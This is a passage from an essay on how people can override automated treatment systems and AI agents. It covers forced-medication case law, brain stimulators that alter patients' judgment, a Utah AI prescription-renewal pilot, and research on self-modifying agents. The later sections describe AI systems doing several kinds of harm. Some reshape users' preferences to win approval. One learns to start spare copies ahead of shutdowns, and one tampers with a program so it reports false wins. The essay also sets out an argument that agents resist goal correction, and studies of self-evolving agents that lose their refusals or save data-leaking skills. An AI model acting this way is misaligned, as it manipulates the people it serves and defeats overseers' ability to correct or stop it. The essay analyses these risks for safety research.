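The third premise is wrong because it allows only two choices, continuing as before or stopping completely. The machine could also hold the present dose, drop to a lower rate that a clinician chose in advance, or call for help. The right choice depends mainly on how long the patient can safely go without the drug and how soon a clinician can arrive. If the sedated man can safely wake up and an anesthesiologist is in the room, stopping the infusion immediately does very little harm. If another patient's blood pressure would collapse within two minutes of stopping and the doctor is five minutes away, there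 is a good case for continuing until the doctor arrives.

This argument supports keeping the patient safe until a person can decide. It does not support continuing to override the patient after the doctor has arrived and agreed with them, and it gives little support to raising the dose in the meantime unless the patient would otherwise be in immediate danger.

### Harper and the prison hearing

In *Washington et al. v. Harper* (1990), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Constitution lets a state force antipsychotic drugs on a seriously mentally ill prisoner if he is a danger to himself or others and the drugs are medically appropriate for him. Walter Harper was serving a sentence for robbery in Washington State when he refused to keep taking the drugs in November 1982. Staff at the psychiatric center that held him then medicated him against his will for about a year under a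 written policy, which the majority upheld.

Harper had argued that the state must first find him incompetent and then show that he would have consented if competent. The majority rejected this argument, and its decision is probably the best legal support for the case for the machine, because it allows doctors to medicate someone who may well have capacity. The facts also supported the third premise. When the state moved Harper to a reformatory where he took no drugs, his condition deteriorated, and he was back at the center after a month.

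But the doctors' ability to predict this was not enough by itself. The decision also relied on danger to others and on the needs of a prison. Outside such settings, an adult with capacity can generally refuse even life-saving treatment.

The policy also entitled Harper to 24 hours' notice of a hearing, and staff could not medicate him during that time. The notice had to give the tentative diagnosis, the facts behind it and the reason the staff thought medication necessary. A psychiatrist, a psychologist and an official of the center heard the case, and none of them could be involved in his current treatment or diagnosis. They could approve medication only by a majority that included the psychiatrist.

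Harper could attend the hearing, present witnesses, question the staff and get help from a lay adviser who understood the psychiatric issues. He could appeal to the center's superintendent, who had 24 hours to decide, and could also seek review in a state court. If treatment went ahead, a committee reviewed it after seven days, and the treating psychiatrist then had to report on it every 14 days.

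Washington's supreme court had wanted a judge to decide, under a stricter standard of proof. The U.S. Supreme Court considered medical professionals better placed to decide, partly because a single hearing may reveal little about a disturbed patient's intentions. This is a fair point, but the panel had little independence. Its members worked alongside the staff whose decision they reviewed, and they met with staff without Harper before the hearing. The majority accepted this because it saw no evidence of bias.

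### Sell and the four conditions

Charles Sell, a former dentist, faced charges of fraud and attempted murder but was too ill to stand trial. He refused antipsychotic drugs, and the government wanted to medicate him so that it could try him. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Sell v. United States* (2003) allows this only if a court finds that:

1. important government interests are at stake, given the facts of the individual case;
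2. the drugs are substantially likely to make the defendant competent and substantially unlikely to have side effects that would interfere with his defense;
3. less intrusive treatments are unlikely to achieve substantially the same results; and
4. the drugs are medically appropriate for him.

Under the third condition, the court must also consider gentler ways of giving the same drugs, such as ordering the defendant to take them or be held in contempt. The justices expected few cases might pass the test and threw out the order against Sell.

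Their main reason was that grounds for medicating Sell for one purpose did not justify medicating him for another. The experts had concentrated on whether he was dangerous. The lower courts decided that he was not, but approved the drugs to make him fit for trial, even though nobody had properly examined the side effects with that purpose in mind. Likewise, a clinician who authorizes a machine to sedate a patient for a procedure has not authorized it to sedate him to stop him from objecting.

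Sell's case also shows how hard it is to tell a symptom from ordinary behavior. He told a nurse he was in love with her and, when told this was inappropriate, said he couldn't help it. The center's doctors considered this dangerous given his history. The appeals court saw little more than infatuation, and the Supreme Court later hinted that the doctors might have been right. Psychiatrists and judges still disagreed about one man after several hearings, so a device should not decide such a question from a sensor reading.

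Defendants normally have to wait until after the trial to appeal. The U.S. Supreme Court let Sell appeal beforehand because even an acquittal could not undo forced medication. Justice Scalia, dissenting with two colleagues, argued that Sell could challenge the order after a conviction. That would protect him from an unfair verdict, but only after he had already been medicated.

Most decisions about medication never reach a court like this one. Every state has a procedure for appointing a guardian who can authorize medication for a patient who isn't competent to decide. Doctors can also treat without consent in an emergency if the patient cannot decide, delay would threaten life or health, and nobody with authority to decide for the patient is available in time. An example is a person who arrives unconscious after a crash. This exception lasts only as long as the emergency and generally doesn't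 apply to a patient with capacity who refuses treatment.

### Which safeguards a loop could supply

A time limit is the easiest safeguard to automate. A pump can require new permission after ten minutes, just as a prison can after seven days, and software can enforce the deadline automatically. The clinician who renews the permission should check the patient as well as the screen, or they will end up pressing "continue" out of habit.

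A loop can also display the reading, the target, the dose and the rule that connects them. This explains the calculation, but a patient who objects is usually asking why he should have the treatment at all. A language model could write a fuller explanation, but that explanation might not match what determined the dose.

Using the least intrusive means is harder for a control loop. A loop can search for the smallest dose that reaches its target, which is an advantage over a fixed dose. But it cannot detect that the patient would be content with a different drug, someone to hold their hand or a less ambitious target unless somebody has built those options into it.

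A control loop cannot independently review its own decisions. Harper's policy excluded anyone involved in his current treatment, which would rule out the controller because it gives the treatment. A second algorithm using the same sensor and target would not help much, because it would tend to repeat the first one's mistakes. A second system with its own data might detect a faulty sensor, but it would still have no authority to decide for the patient. An appeal needs a person for the same reason, though the machine can page that person and supply a record of what happened.

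The most important safeguard may be to limit treatment while people decide whether to override an objection. Harper's staff could not medicate him between the notice and the hearing, and the judge who first approved drugs for Sell suspended the order so that he could appeal. An ordinary control loop keeps dosing until somebody intervenes. Designers could reverse this default so that, after an objection, the machine stops raising the dose, moves to a safe rate the clinician chose beforehand, and calls someone. In most cases, a mistaken or confused objection would then lead to a few minutes of lighter treatment, which is much less harmful than ignoring a real one.

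### Who can override existing devices

Medical devices already divide authority between patient, clinician and software in different ways.

| Device | Who decides the dose | How the patient can refuse | How the patient can get more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid insulin pump | Software and patient | Skip a manual dose, suspend or remove the pump | Enter a manual dose |
| iLet | Software | Pause insulin or remove the pump | Lower the glucose target slightly |
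| Patient-controlled analgesia | Patient, within a clinician's limits | Leave the button alone | Press the button |
| Closed-loop general anesthesia | Software, with an anesthesiologist watching | Only before the operation | Cannot ask |

Hybrid insulin pumps automate part of the treatment, but the user still enters the carbohydrates in a meal and may order correction doses when glucose is high. A comparison by Stony Brook Medicine (2023) lists settings on three such pumps that change user-delivered doses, including the ratio of insulin to carbohydrate. The iLet has no such settings.

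Users of the iLet insulin pump describe a meal only as "usual," "more," or "less," and the pump calculates the insulin dose. In the trial by Russell and colleagues, the normal glucose target was 120 milligrams per deciliter, and users could raise or lower it by 10. According to guidance from ADCES, an association of diabetes educators, the target is the only adjustable setting and the pump has no manual mode, so users cannot order or change a dose.

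Users can still pause insulin delivery. ADCES (2026) describes a feature that suspends insulin for a period the user specifies, and Beta Bionics' *iLet Bionic Pancreas System User Guide* has a section on it. A timed pause is an override but not a full stop, since delivery can resume without a new human decision. This is sensible for insulin because forgetting to restart it could be dangerous. But the pause doesn't change the glucose target, so if glucose rises in the meantime, the pump will probably deliver more insulin afterward. A user who objects to the target itself can only move it by 10 mg/dL or take the pump off.

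An iLet user can pause insulin but cannot tell the device to give a dose, much as a patient with capacity can legally refuse a treatment but usually cannot compel a doctor to provide one. The comparison is imperfect because people with diabetes have long chosen their own doses, and some will mind losing that choice. A user who wanted more insulin might get around the restriction by announcing a meal she wasn't going to eat. Because the algorithm adapts to her, this false information could make later doses worse.

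Patient-controlled analgesia gives the patient far more authority. She presses a button for a small dose of an opioid, and further presses then have no effect for a preset interval. She judges for herself whether her pain warrants a dose, and she can refuse one by not pressing. Requiring a press also protects her from overdose, because a patient who becomes too drowsy tends to stop pressing. This protection fails if a relative presses the button for her, and it is weaker if the pump also runs a continuous background infusion.

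Under general anesthesia, patients cannot object, so they exercise their authority by consenting before the operation and through an anesthesiologist who acts on their behalf during it. Neither arrangement fully covers light sedation, in which patients can speak but a control loop built for unconscious patients has no input for what they say. A simple remedy would be a handheld button that lets the patient hold or lower the dose and call the anesthesiologist, without anyone first having to judge the patient's capacity to make decisions.

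### AI systems that renew prescriptions

AI systems have begun to take part in medication decisions that are made much more slowly than a pump's. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes the first state-approved program in the United States that lets an AI system take part in prescription renewal decisions. The program lasts 12 months, according to KSL's *AI technology set to transform drug prescription renewals in Utah*. Doctronic's system covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. Physicians review its output for the first 250 patients, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026).

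The program has some of the safeguards discussed above. It excludes high-risk drugs and refers uncertain cases to human clinicians (Medical Economics, *Utah lets AI refill chronic prescriptions in state-backed pilot program*, 2026), and physicians can override the system's decisions (TechBuzz News, 2026). The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* describes the renewals as routine and guideline-based, so the system does not adjust doses from one measurement to the next as a pump does.

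The evidence for the accuracy of Doctronic's AI comes from the company. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports a Doctronic study of urgent-care telehealth cases in which the AI's diagnosis matched the clinician's in four out of five cases and its treatment plan was consistent with the clinician's in 99 percent. The cases were not prescription renewals, and agreement with a clinician does not show that the patient wanted the treatment.

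A patient in Utah can refuse medication far more easily than the man on the sedation machine, because she can leave the tablets in the bottle. The risk is that nobody will ask whether she wants to keep taking them. A renewal appointment is one of the few occasions when a patient on long-term medication can mention that she would like to stop. Her health record might also contain that wish. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) examined whether the pilot should require access to existing records.

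Medical Economics notes that one of the program's aims is to improve compliance, meaning that patients take their drugs as prescribed. This is reasonable, since many people miss doses because they forget or cannot get a refill. But a system that targets compliance will record a deliberate decision to stop as a missed dose. If a patient writes that she no longer wants her antidepressant, the system should stop renewing it and tell a clinician, who can discuss how to come off it safely. It should not send her another reminder, because that would treat her objection as a disturbance to be corrected.

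## When the system changes the person who can object

The man under light sedation could at least say "stop" before the machine raised his dose. If the drug had worked faster, he would have gone quiet, and a nurse could not have told from his calm whether he had accepted the drug or it had removed his wish to refuse it.

This is an altered will, the only way of losing an override that played no part in the aircraft accidents. It can happen whenever a control loop acts on the mood, arousal or beliefs of the person who can override it.

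*Influenced consent* is agreement, or a lack of objection, that the system's own action helped to produce. It can be legitimate. A painkiller makes patients more willing to continue because it relieves their pain, which is a good reason to continue. Consent is doubtful when the treatment changes how a person weighs her reasons, for example by making her indifferent to a side effect she used to hate. The two cases can overlap, since pain relief also improves mood, which can change how she weighs her reasons.

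### How much silence shows

Suppose 200 people use a device, and half of them would want to stop if the device had no effect on their judgment. At first, 90 of those 100 complain, as do 5 of the 100 who are content. About 90 percent of the 105 who stay silent want to continue, so silence is fairly good evidence of consent.

Now suppose a new version also calms people, so that only 10 of the unwilling complain. Of the 185 silent users, only 51 percent want to continue, hardly more than the 50 percent in the whole group. But the hospital receives 15 complaints instead of 95 and may well conclude that the device has improved.

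The system's influence can also lead a person to refuse treatment. *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making* (Meier and D'Sa, 2025) describes a hypothetical patient, Ruth, who has Parkinson's disease and bowel cancer. Her deep brain stimulator, a device in the chest that sends current through electrodes in the brain, improves her movement but lowers her mood. She rejects a difficult operation that might remove the cancer when the stimulator is on, but feels able to face it when the stimulator is off. Ruth has the capacity to decide in both states, so assessing her capacity would not reveal a problem.

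Ruth's low mood is a side effect, but some devices are designed to change mood. *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* (Richter, 2026) discusses a fictional patient, Cora, whose implant records her brain activity and adjusts the stimulation to treat her depression. If Cora goes to a funeral, the implant may register her grief as a deviation and correct it. She may then not object, because the correction has made her feel better.

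### The man who chose the psychiatric ward

Leentjens, Visser-Vandewalle and colleagues (2004), in *Manipulation of mental competence*, described a patient whose ability to decide depended on his stimulator. He was 62 and had received the implant three years earlier for advanced Parkinson's disease. The stimulation had made him manic, and a mood-stabilizing drug did not help. He behaved chaotically, had an inflated sense of his importance and ran up serious debts. His doctors considered him mentally incompetent.

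Adjusting the stimulator restored the patient's insight and judgment, but his Parkinson's symptoms became so severe that he could not leave his bed. No setting avoided both problems, so he could live either in a nursing home, bedridden and clear-headed, or on a chronic psychiatric ward, manic and able to move.

The doctors treated him as competent to choose while the stimulation was off. He chose the ward and was legally committed to a regional psychiatric hospital. Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017), in *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie*, add that the margin between too little stimulation and too much had shrunk as his disease progressed. He therefore probably did not face this choice when he agreed to the implant.

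Doctors chose the settings on his stimulator, so it was not a closed loop. This also left him with less control than a patient on tablets has. Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert point out that a patient can reduce or stop a drug at once, but depends largely on the doctor to adjust a stimulator.

The choice also took away his ability to reconsider it. The philosopher Glannon, in *Stimulating brains, altering minds*, therefore argues that the medical team had to offer to pause the stimulation later, so that his judgment could return and they could ask him again. But if he competently refused such a pause in advance, Glannon thinks the team would have to respect that. This seems too strong, because a single decision would then govern the rest of his life when checking it might require only some hours in bed. Still, he might have dreaded those hours more than anything else, since he would spend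 them fully aware of his situation.

Nobody knows how he saw it. Philosophers have suggested that he may have felt more like himself with the stimulator on, but Richter objects that without the patient's testimony, this is speculation.

### Whose answer should count?

Suppose a patient writes, before getting an implant, that doctors should remove it if her personality changes badly. Her personality does change, but she can still make decisions and wants to keep the implant. Her earlier self is an obvious authority because the device hadn't affected her yet, but she had also never experienced life with it. Richter considers removal far too intrusive in such a case, whatever the patient wrote earlier.

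If the decisions a patient makes during treatment have authority, she keeps every patient's right to change her mind. But stimulation can impair the judgment a patient needs to assess it, as it did for the man with Parkinson's disease. Patients can also become very attached to a setting. The review *Qualitative studies involving users of clinical neurotechnology* lists a 2021 interview study of ten Australian patients titled "Woe Betides Anybody Who Tries to Turn me Down." That remark could express gratitude for a treatment that works or be a symptom.

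Suspending the treatment worked for him, but it would fail for Margaret, another of Meier and D'Sa's hypothetical patients. Stimulation controls her epilepsy. Without it she has seizures that make it hard to retain and weigh information, so she decides best with the device on. Turning off a treatment brings back the illness, which can distort judgment as much as the device does. If Cora's stimulation were suspended, for example, she would have to decide while depressed whether treating her depression was worthwhile.

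After treatment, a person knows how it turned out, but the treatment may also have changed their ability to object to it. For example, if an operation permanently removed the ability to regret anything, everyone who had it would approve of it, including people who fought it on the way to the operating room. Their approval would be no evidence that the operation was right, because they would approve either way.

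None of the four can settle every case. The man's answer with the stimulator off deserved weight because he was competent when he gave it, had lived in both states and was choosing between real alternatives. It would have deserved more if it had matched what he had cared about for years. *Deep Brain Stimulation, Authenticity and Value* (Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu, 2017) develops a similar account, in which authenticity depends on a person's values over time. Glannon mentions Freud, who had a painful oral cancer and for years took nothing stronger than aspirin so that he could think clearly. A sudden request from Freud for heavy sedation would have needed more explanation than the same request from most people. But this approach risks holding people to values they have good reasons to abandon.

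### Deciding for a later self

An *advance directive* is an instruction that a competent person gives about her care for a time when she can no longer decide. In a *self-binding agreement*, she also asks others to overrule what she says later. Someone with recurring episodes of mania might write, "If I stop sleeping and start giving my money away, take me to the hospital even if I refuse."

She has a strong case that people should honor the agreement. She knows from earlier episodes what she will do, and she is the one who will live with the debts afterward. If her family ignores the agreement out of respect for her freedom, the mania effectively determines what she does.

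The objection is that the agreement lets her earlier decision silence her now. This is worse than ordinarily overruling her, because her protest can count as proof that the agreement applies. In control-loop terms, she locked the set point when she wrote the agreement, and her refusal is now treated as a disturbance. Yet she may be refusing because the ward treated her badly last time, which she couldn't have taken into account if she wrote the agreement before that stay.

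The objection is much stronger if the person still has the capacity to decide. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that request and order fast food. Alice made the first request because of health problems, but nothing in the example suggests that they impair her judgment, and she may simply have changed her mind. The assistant could reasonably remind her of her earlier request, or make her wait ten minutes if she had agreed to that, but it should not keep refusing.

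Honoring the agreement with the woman with mania seems right if it names specific signs, a person rather than the machine treating her confirms that they are present, and it expires unless she renews it while well. The case of the man with Parkinson's disease is less clear because he was not trying to bind himself. As Glannon notes, he wanted to move again, and mania was a side effect of the treatment that let him do so.

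### What people with brain implants say

Much of this debate rests on thought experiments and a few unusual cases. The interview studies are small, and most involve devices simpler than Cora's.

*Embodiment and Estrangement* reports on six people with epilepsy in the first human trial of an "intelligent" brain-computer interface, which warned them of likely seizures but left the response to them. Five gave interviews and one answered by email. Even so, they disagreed sharply about how the device affected their sense of control. One felt "more in control" and did not think the device had changed them as a person. Another said it "made me feel I had no control."

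Adaptive stimulators go further and adjust the current automatically. In *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials*, 57 percent of the researchers interviewed raised concerns about patients' autonomy and control over stimulation. One imagined a patient who regards a tremor as a mere dysfunction but mood as "much more your core sense of being," which is a plausible guess but not a patient's own account.

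For *Changes in Patients' Desired Control of Their Deep Brain Stimulation* (2021), Merner and colleagues interviewed 52 people with Parkinson's disease before surgery and three and six months after it. They asked how much control participants wanted over the stimulator and how much they felt they had over their lives. Over time, participants felt more in control of their lives and wanted less control over the device. Neither change was related to how much their movement had improved.

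People probably stop wanting to manage the device because it lets them get on with their lives. But they would give the same answers if the device itself had weakened their wish for control. Repeating the interviews with the stimulation paused would help distinguish these explanations.

*Personal and relational changes following deep brain stimulation for treatment-resistant depression* reports interviews with six patients and five caregivers, held before surgery and nine months after stimulation began. Patients who benefited felt reconnected with who they had been before the depression, though still far from who they wanted to be. This is some evidence that changing mood through stimulation need not estrange people from themselves, but it does not show what would happen if a control loop adjusted their mood all day.

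### When approval becomes the target

In the cases so far, treatment changed the person either as a side effect or on purpose. A system can also have an incentive to change people if it maximizes their approval. A stimulator that tuned itself to raise a patient's own ratings might settle on a setting that causes mania, since people with mania often feel wonderful.

Carroll and colleagues model this problem mathematically. In the usual model of a decision-making AI system, a fixed reward function *R* scores each action. They add a variable *θ* for the person's cognitive state, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change *θ* as well as the world. If the person scores each action as she is at that moment, the system maximizes the expected value of

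Σₜ *R*_θₜ(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁)

where *s* is the state of the world, *a* is the action and *t* counts the steps. The subscript on *θ* is the source of the trouble, because the system can raise its score by doing what the person wants or by changing who does the scoring.

In their example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially dislikes them and scores the first showing at −100. It turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so he scores each later showing at +100. If doing nothing scores 0, the totals depend on which Bob does the scoring:

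| Times shown | Bob at each step | Bob at the end | Bob at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | +100 | −100 |
| 2 | 0 | +200 | −200 |
| 3 | +100 | +300 | −300 |

A system that plans three steps ahead and maximizes the first column of scores will change Bob, even though he didn't want it to. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a simplified setting in which the person can change only once. If average approval can be higher after the change than is possible without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will make the change, however much the person dislikes it at first.

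Letting the final Bob do the scoring is worse, because the system then has an incentive to influence him from the first step. Carroll and colleagues compare this with the common method of training language models on human ratings, in which people judge a response after reading it. A model can earn a better rating by flattering the rater or hiding information.

Using only Bob's initial preferences protects him in this example, but the same approach can trap someone who is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences. The system will try to keep him one, even if he later has doubts. Similarly, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life. An assistant that follows his initial ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there even though he is unhappy.

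Making a system plan less far ahead can remove its incentive to change Bob but create other incentives. For example, clickbait gets attention immediately and reduces trust later, so a system that looks only one step ahead has more reason to use it.

Carroll and colleagues also propose a cautious rule under which a system may influence someone only if every version of that person would rate the outcome at least as highly as having the system do nothing. In Bob's case, only doing nothing satisfies the rule. That is the right answer for conspiracy theories, but the rule could stop a tutor or a therapist from doing much good. If the example were instead about piano lessons that a child hates at first and later loves, the numbers would be the same, but most people would welcome the influence. People therefore still have to judge which changes are acceptable, even when they can use the mathematics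 to identify a system's incentive to cause them.

These are proofs and toy examples, so they show what an ideal optimizer would do rather than how often real products do it.

### Pauses, second people and limits

For brain stimulation, the most promising remedy is a scheduled pause. Meier and D'Sa propose asking patients about their treatment once with the stimulator on and once with it off. If the answers match, they would treat the preference as unaffected by the stimulation. Otherwise, the doctors at least know they have a conflict to resolve. The pause needs to be scheduled because a patient under the device's influence may see no reason to request it.

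Stimulation can take up to a few hours to wear off, while some psychiatric drugs take weeks and can cause withdrawal when stopped. Implanting electrodes leaves scars, and long-term stimulation may change the brain slightly, so turning off the current does not fully restore the earlier person. Matching answers are therefore weaker evidence after ten years of stimulation than after a week.

A pause helps much less when the system influences people by changing their beliefs. Bob will still believe the conspiracy theories after he closes the app, and Carroll and colleagues warn that if he is asked again, he may just ask for more. For systems that persuade, the useful baseline is a judgment that someone recorded before the influence began.

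A trusted second person, chosen by the patient before treatment starts, can notice what the patient doesn't, such as debts piling up. But relatives have their own interests. For example, a calm patient is easier to live with. *Deep brain stimulation, authenticity and value: further reflections* (2017) also warns that patients can feel alienated if others try to impose values on them. It therefore seems safest to let the second person trigger a pause and a review, but not increase the treatment. If the system can talk, the second person should also get information from elsewhere, because the system could influence them too.

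The strictest remedy is to forbid loops from controlling mood, arousal or belief. For belief, this is reasonable when the person hasn't asked for help changing her mind. For mood and arousal, it would rule out automated sedation and implants like Cora's, which may help people whom nothing else has helped. A narrower limit would let a loop adjust mood within a range the patient agreed to beforehand, but forbid it from optimizing for measures of her satisfaction, complaints or use of the off switch. The treatment could still weaken her objections as a side effect, but the system wouldn't be optimizing for that.

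Cora would still need a way to keep her grief. Richter suggests that the device should ask before it stimulates, but concedes that asking several times a day seems impractical. An off switch would be simpler, but Cora would have to use it before the funeral, while she still wanted to be sad.

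## Controllers that change themselves

Cora's implant changed how she felt, but she could learn how it behaved. Learning this is harder with a *self-modifying controller*, which changes its own parameters, rules, memory or code while in use. An override that passed its test at installation may fail a month later, even though nobody has touched the device.

### Four levels of self-modification

| Level | What changes in use | What can happen to an override that worked at installation |
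|---|---|---|
| Fixed controller | Only its running total of past error | It keeps working as tested while the hardware and surroundings stay the same |
| Adaptive controller | Parameters, such as how strongly it reacts | The same human action has a larger or smaller effect |
| Learning agent | Its policy, the rule that selects an action in each situation | The agent offsets the human action in advance or finds a way around it |
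| Self-editing agent | Its memory, tools or code | The agent loses the instruction, or the code that obeys it |

A fixed controller at least fails the same way every time. If the pump undoes the nurse's cut on Monday, it will do the same on Friday, so the hospital can find the problem once and fix it.

An adaptive controller can change how much of a human's instruction it cancels. If the purely proportional controller described earlier raised its own gain from 1 to 4, the lasting effect of the nurse's cut would shrink from 2 to 0.8. Her own action could cause such a change. If she clamps the line to halve the flow, the controller receives the same data as it would if the patient had become half as sensitive to the drug, so it may react more strongly from then on. When she removes the clamp, it will overreact until it has retuned itself.

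A learning agent can do more than react strongly. If its reward depends on keeping a company's web server running, it might learn that shutdowns tend to come on maintenance nights and start a spare copy beforehand. (Preventing an agent from learning to avoid or seek interruptions is the separate problem of safe interruptibility.)

An agent can reach the fourth level even if the AI model inside it never changes. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) separates the model's frozen parameters from the scaffolding, meaning the prompts, tools and code around the model. The agent changes the scaffolding, so an engineer who approves only the model hasn't checked the part that changes. Once the agent has written a diagnostic script, it can use the script in every later round to check and adopt edits that it couldn't have validated before. In the most thorough version, which the survey *Self-Improvements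 in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) calls full scaffolding self-improvement, the agent also rewrites the procedure that produces its improvements.

### Learned compensation

Suppose the nurse cuts the sedative by 4 at ten o'clock every night and opens the valve again every morning. The set point is still 10, and each night begins with the output at 10. The original controller retains nothing from previous nights, so each night the effect drops to 6 and then climbs back.

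Now suppose engineers add a simple learning rule. The controller stores an advance increase, *a*, for ten o'clock. After each night it adds half of the error it measured at the moment of the cut:

*a*(next night) = *a*(tonight) + ½ × (10 − effect right after the cut)

| Night | Advance increase | Effect right after the cut | Effect if she doesn't cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 12 |
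| 3 | 3 | 9 | 13 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 9.5 | 13.5 |
| Eventually | 4 | 10 | 14 |

The controller ends up raising its output by 4 at ten o'clock, which cancels the nurse's cut from the first step. The increase is also dangerous if she is ten minutes late or a colleague who doesn't make the cut takes over, because the patient then gets too much drug until the loop corrects it (right-hand column).

The failure has also become harder to diagnose. On the first night the nurse could see the effect fall and return, a sign that the controller had undone her instruction. Now the effect doesn't change at all, and she may conclude that the valve is broken. Comparing the controller's output with and without her cut won't help at first, because at ten o'clock the output is 14 either way. She would need a record from the day of installation, when the output was 10.

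If she had entered 6 as the set point every night instead, the same kind of learning would have helped her by bringing the effect to 6 sooner. The switch that disconnects the pump would still work, because the pump can't deliver the drug without power, whatever the controller has learned.

Learning a daily pattern often helps the patient, and FDA recommends that designers of closed-loop devices account for regular rhythms in the body, such as the daily cycle. But the sedation reading alone doesn't show whether a nightly change comes from the patient's body or from a nurse's intervention. A sensor on the valve could show when someone has intervened, and the controller could exclude those periods from the data it learns from. However, it would then learn least about the patients who need the most intervention.

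### Judging the future by the present goal

The learning pump still has the set point a clinician gave it, but an agent that can edit its own code might also change its goal. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) works out when an agent would choose to do this.

With every action, the agent in their model does something in the world and chooses the policy or utility function it will use at the next step. A utility function scores the course of events at every step, here between 0 and 1. Ordinary learning doesn't count as self-modification in this model, because a standard learning algorithm keeps the same rule for turning experience into actions even as its behavior changes.

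Two of the agents they define differ in a subscript. At time *t*, each picks the plan with the highest expected total:

- Hedonistic agent: Σₖ γᵏ⁻ᵗ *u*ₖ₊₁(*h*ₖ)
- Realistic agent: Σₖ γᵏ⁻ᵗ *u*ₜ(*h*ₖ)

Here *h*ₖ is everything that has happened up to step *k*, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. The hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then, while the realistic agent scores the whole future with its current one.

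Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that plays chess through a text interface with a bug. By typing a certain command, the agent can replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose γ is 0.9 and honest play scores an average of 0.6 per step, for a total of 0.6 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 6. After the command, the agent would score 1 at every step, for a total of 10, so the hedonistic agent types it. The realistic agent counts how much chess its future self would win. If that future self, with no reason to win, would score only 0.1 per step under the original utility function, the total after the command would be 1 instead of 6, so the realistic agent keeps playing.

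A third agent also uses its present utility function but wrongly assumes that changing itself won't affect how it chooses actions in the future. It is therefore indifferent to self-modification and may damage itself by accident.

The main theorem is that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later switches to will also choose optimal actions by the original goal. An agent therefore keeps its goal if it can predict the effects of changing itself and judges them by its current goal. The theorem doesn't rule out the agent tampering with the chess program so that it reports false wins, because this changes the agent's evidence and not its goal.

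### The argument that an agent will resist correction

Goal preservation is welcome if the goal is right. If the designers made a mistake, it could make the mistake hard to fix:

1. The agent chooses actions by how well the future scores under its present goal.
2. If people give it a new goal, its later actions will serve the new goal.
3. Those actions will score worse under the present goal.
4. The agent can prevent the change at a lower cost than accepting it.
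5. Therefore the agent will prevent the change.

Everitt and colleagues accept this conclusion, writing that an agent with a misspecified goal "will resist" attempts to change it. But this is a remark about the theorem's consequences. The theorem doesn't prove it, because their model covers an agent that changes itself but not people changing the agent.

The argument also assumes that the agent can predict the correction, understand what it would do, and resist it in some way. The agent's goal must depend on outcomes far enough ahead for the correction to matter, and must not already give weight to being correctable. The agent must also behave consistently enough to be described as having a present goal. The PID controller in the pump cannot predict a correction, so it does not resist a new set point.

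Consistency is the most doubtful assumption for agents built on language models, because the same model may interpret the same written goal differently on different days. The argument is a good reason to expect resistance from a capable agent with a fixed, long-term goal, but it doesn't show that such an agent exists.

### What self-evolving agents lose

Experiments have mostly studied agents that accumulate notes, procedures and small edits. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested changes to four parts of an agent: its model, memory, tools and workflow (the order of steps it follows).

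In an experiment on the effects of memory, a coding agent worked on software problems for three rounds and wrote down strategies from its own attempts. Beforehand, the agent refused 99.4 percent of requests for harmful code in a standard test. With its strategies in the prompt, it refused 54.4 percent. Telling it to treat the strategies as reference material and decide for itself raised the refusal rate only to 66.9 percent.

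Changing the agent's workflow also made it less safe. When software rearranged the steps to improve results on ordinary programming problems, refusals fell from 36.3 to 5.6 percent. The new workflow produced three answers and combined them, which looked harmless, but with a malicious request the combining step could favor the most detailed answer, which was also more dangerous. The evidence on tools is weaker. Agents that made and reused their own tools behaved unsafely in 65.5 percent of cases on average, but each model faced only 25 cases, and there was no comparison with the same agents before they made tools.

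This can happen even when the agents' experiences are harmless. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, let agents learn only from harmless web tasks and then gave them harmful ones. An agent using GPT-4o carried out 37 percent of the harmful tasks before learning and 50 percent afterward. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate rose from 17 to 23 percent. Replacing the agents' memories of the harmless tasks with extra instructions of the same length returned the rates to about their original levels, so longer prompts did not cause the increase. The memories described how to get things done, with little about when to hold back. Adding memories of refusals made the agents safer but also led them to refuse harmless requests.

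In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied agents that save procedures as reusable "skills". In one example, a user asks for a script that sends local settings files to an outside address and has the agent save it as the team's standard. Much later, somebody asks for the standard scripts, and the agent includes the leak. All 21 combinations of agent and learning method they tested wrote unsafe skills, and 15 later caused harm in a fresh session of harmless tasks.

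In Mao and colleagues' experiment, replacing the malicious tasks during learning with harmless ones cut the average rate of harm from 13.1 to 1.5 percent. This need not contradict Zhao and colleagues' findings, because Zhao and colleagues made harmful requests in the final test, while Mao and colleagues made harmless ones. Together, the results suggest that harmless experience can make an agent more willing to obey a harmful request without making it do much harm unasked.

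### Instructions lost in a summary

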